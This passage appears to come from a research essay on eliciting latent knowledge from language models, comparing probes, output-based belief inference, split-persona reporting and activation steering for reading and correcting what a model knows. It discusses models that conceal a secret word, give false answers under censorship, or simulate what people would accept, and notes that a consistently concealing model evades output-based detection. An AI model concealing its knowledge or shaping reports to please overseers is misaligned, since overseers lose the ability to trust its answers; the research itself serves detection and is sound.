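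The researchers could add scenarios in which they secretly tampered with the camera. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers pairs of this kind, where the footage is identical but the diamond is safe in one case and stolen in the other. A human simulator given only the footage has to give the same answer for both. If B reads the guard's conclusion, its score should stay the same while A's changes. But A might be reading the beliefs of the people who staged the theft, which are more accurate than the guard's but still human beliefs.

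The swap would leave some questions open. It might change both the scale and the log if the two directions overlap, and A's direction might carry different information on complicated plans than on simple ones. Repeating the swap on the complicated plan would show whether the direction still affects the predicted scale reading there. It would not show whether the model's estimate is right, and no probe can correct the estimate if it is wrong.

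For reports on questions we can't check, then, it seems worth requiring evidence that the model uses the signal for some output, even if the signal doesn't drive the answer in dispute. For example, in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it, and the word appeared in neither its prompt nor its training data. The word must influence the hints for them to be any good. Methods that read the model's activations recovered the word, and so did methods that used only its outputs.

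Researchers can also look for a model's estimate in the pattern of its outputs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a hidden belief about each case from many of a model's responses, then measures how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability captures. The stated probability captured over 90% in the best models and considerably less in weak ones, so asking a capable model for a probability may often be enough. But the method couldn't expose a model that consistently concealed something, because all its responses would indicate the same false belief.

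*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows. This persona can use far more of the model's computation than a linear probe can, which might help it express knowledge that no single direction captures. But the extra computation also gives it more ways to simulate what people would accept.

### Correcting the answer

Correcting a model's answer by changing its activations requires a direction that the answer depends on, and a probe that accurately reports what the model knows may not find one. When Mallen and colleagues reflected activations along their probes' directions, the effect was relatively small in the middle layers, where the probes transferred best. They suggest that the altered activations may have caused errors that built up over the remaining layers, so the answer may still depend on those directions.

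The correction must also suit each question, because a fixed push towards "true" does harm when the right answer is "false". To correct a yes-or-no answer, a researcher could read the truth with a probe and then push along the direction that controls the model's answer, which may differ from the probe's direction, as in Jayabahu's instructed Gemma. But such a system answers correctly because the probe has already determined the answer, and the push only makes the model output it.

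If only the correctness of the output matters, and not how the model arrives at it, there is no need to change the activations. Gekhman and colleagues used a probe to choose among a model's sampled answers. The probe has to rank the answers well, but it doesn't have to supply a direction that can steer the model. This method can't help when the right answer is not among the samples.

Casademunt and colleagues most reliably got more truthful answers from the censored models by removing the chat format, showing the models truthful answers to other questions, or fine-tuning them on honest answers to unrelated questions. The first two methods use only prompting and need no access to activations. The strongest techniques also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none of them eliminated the false answers.
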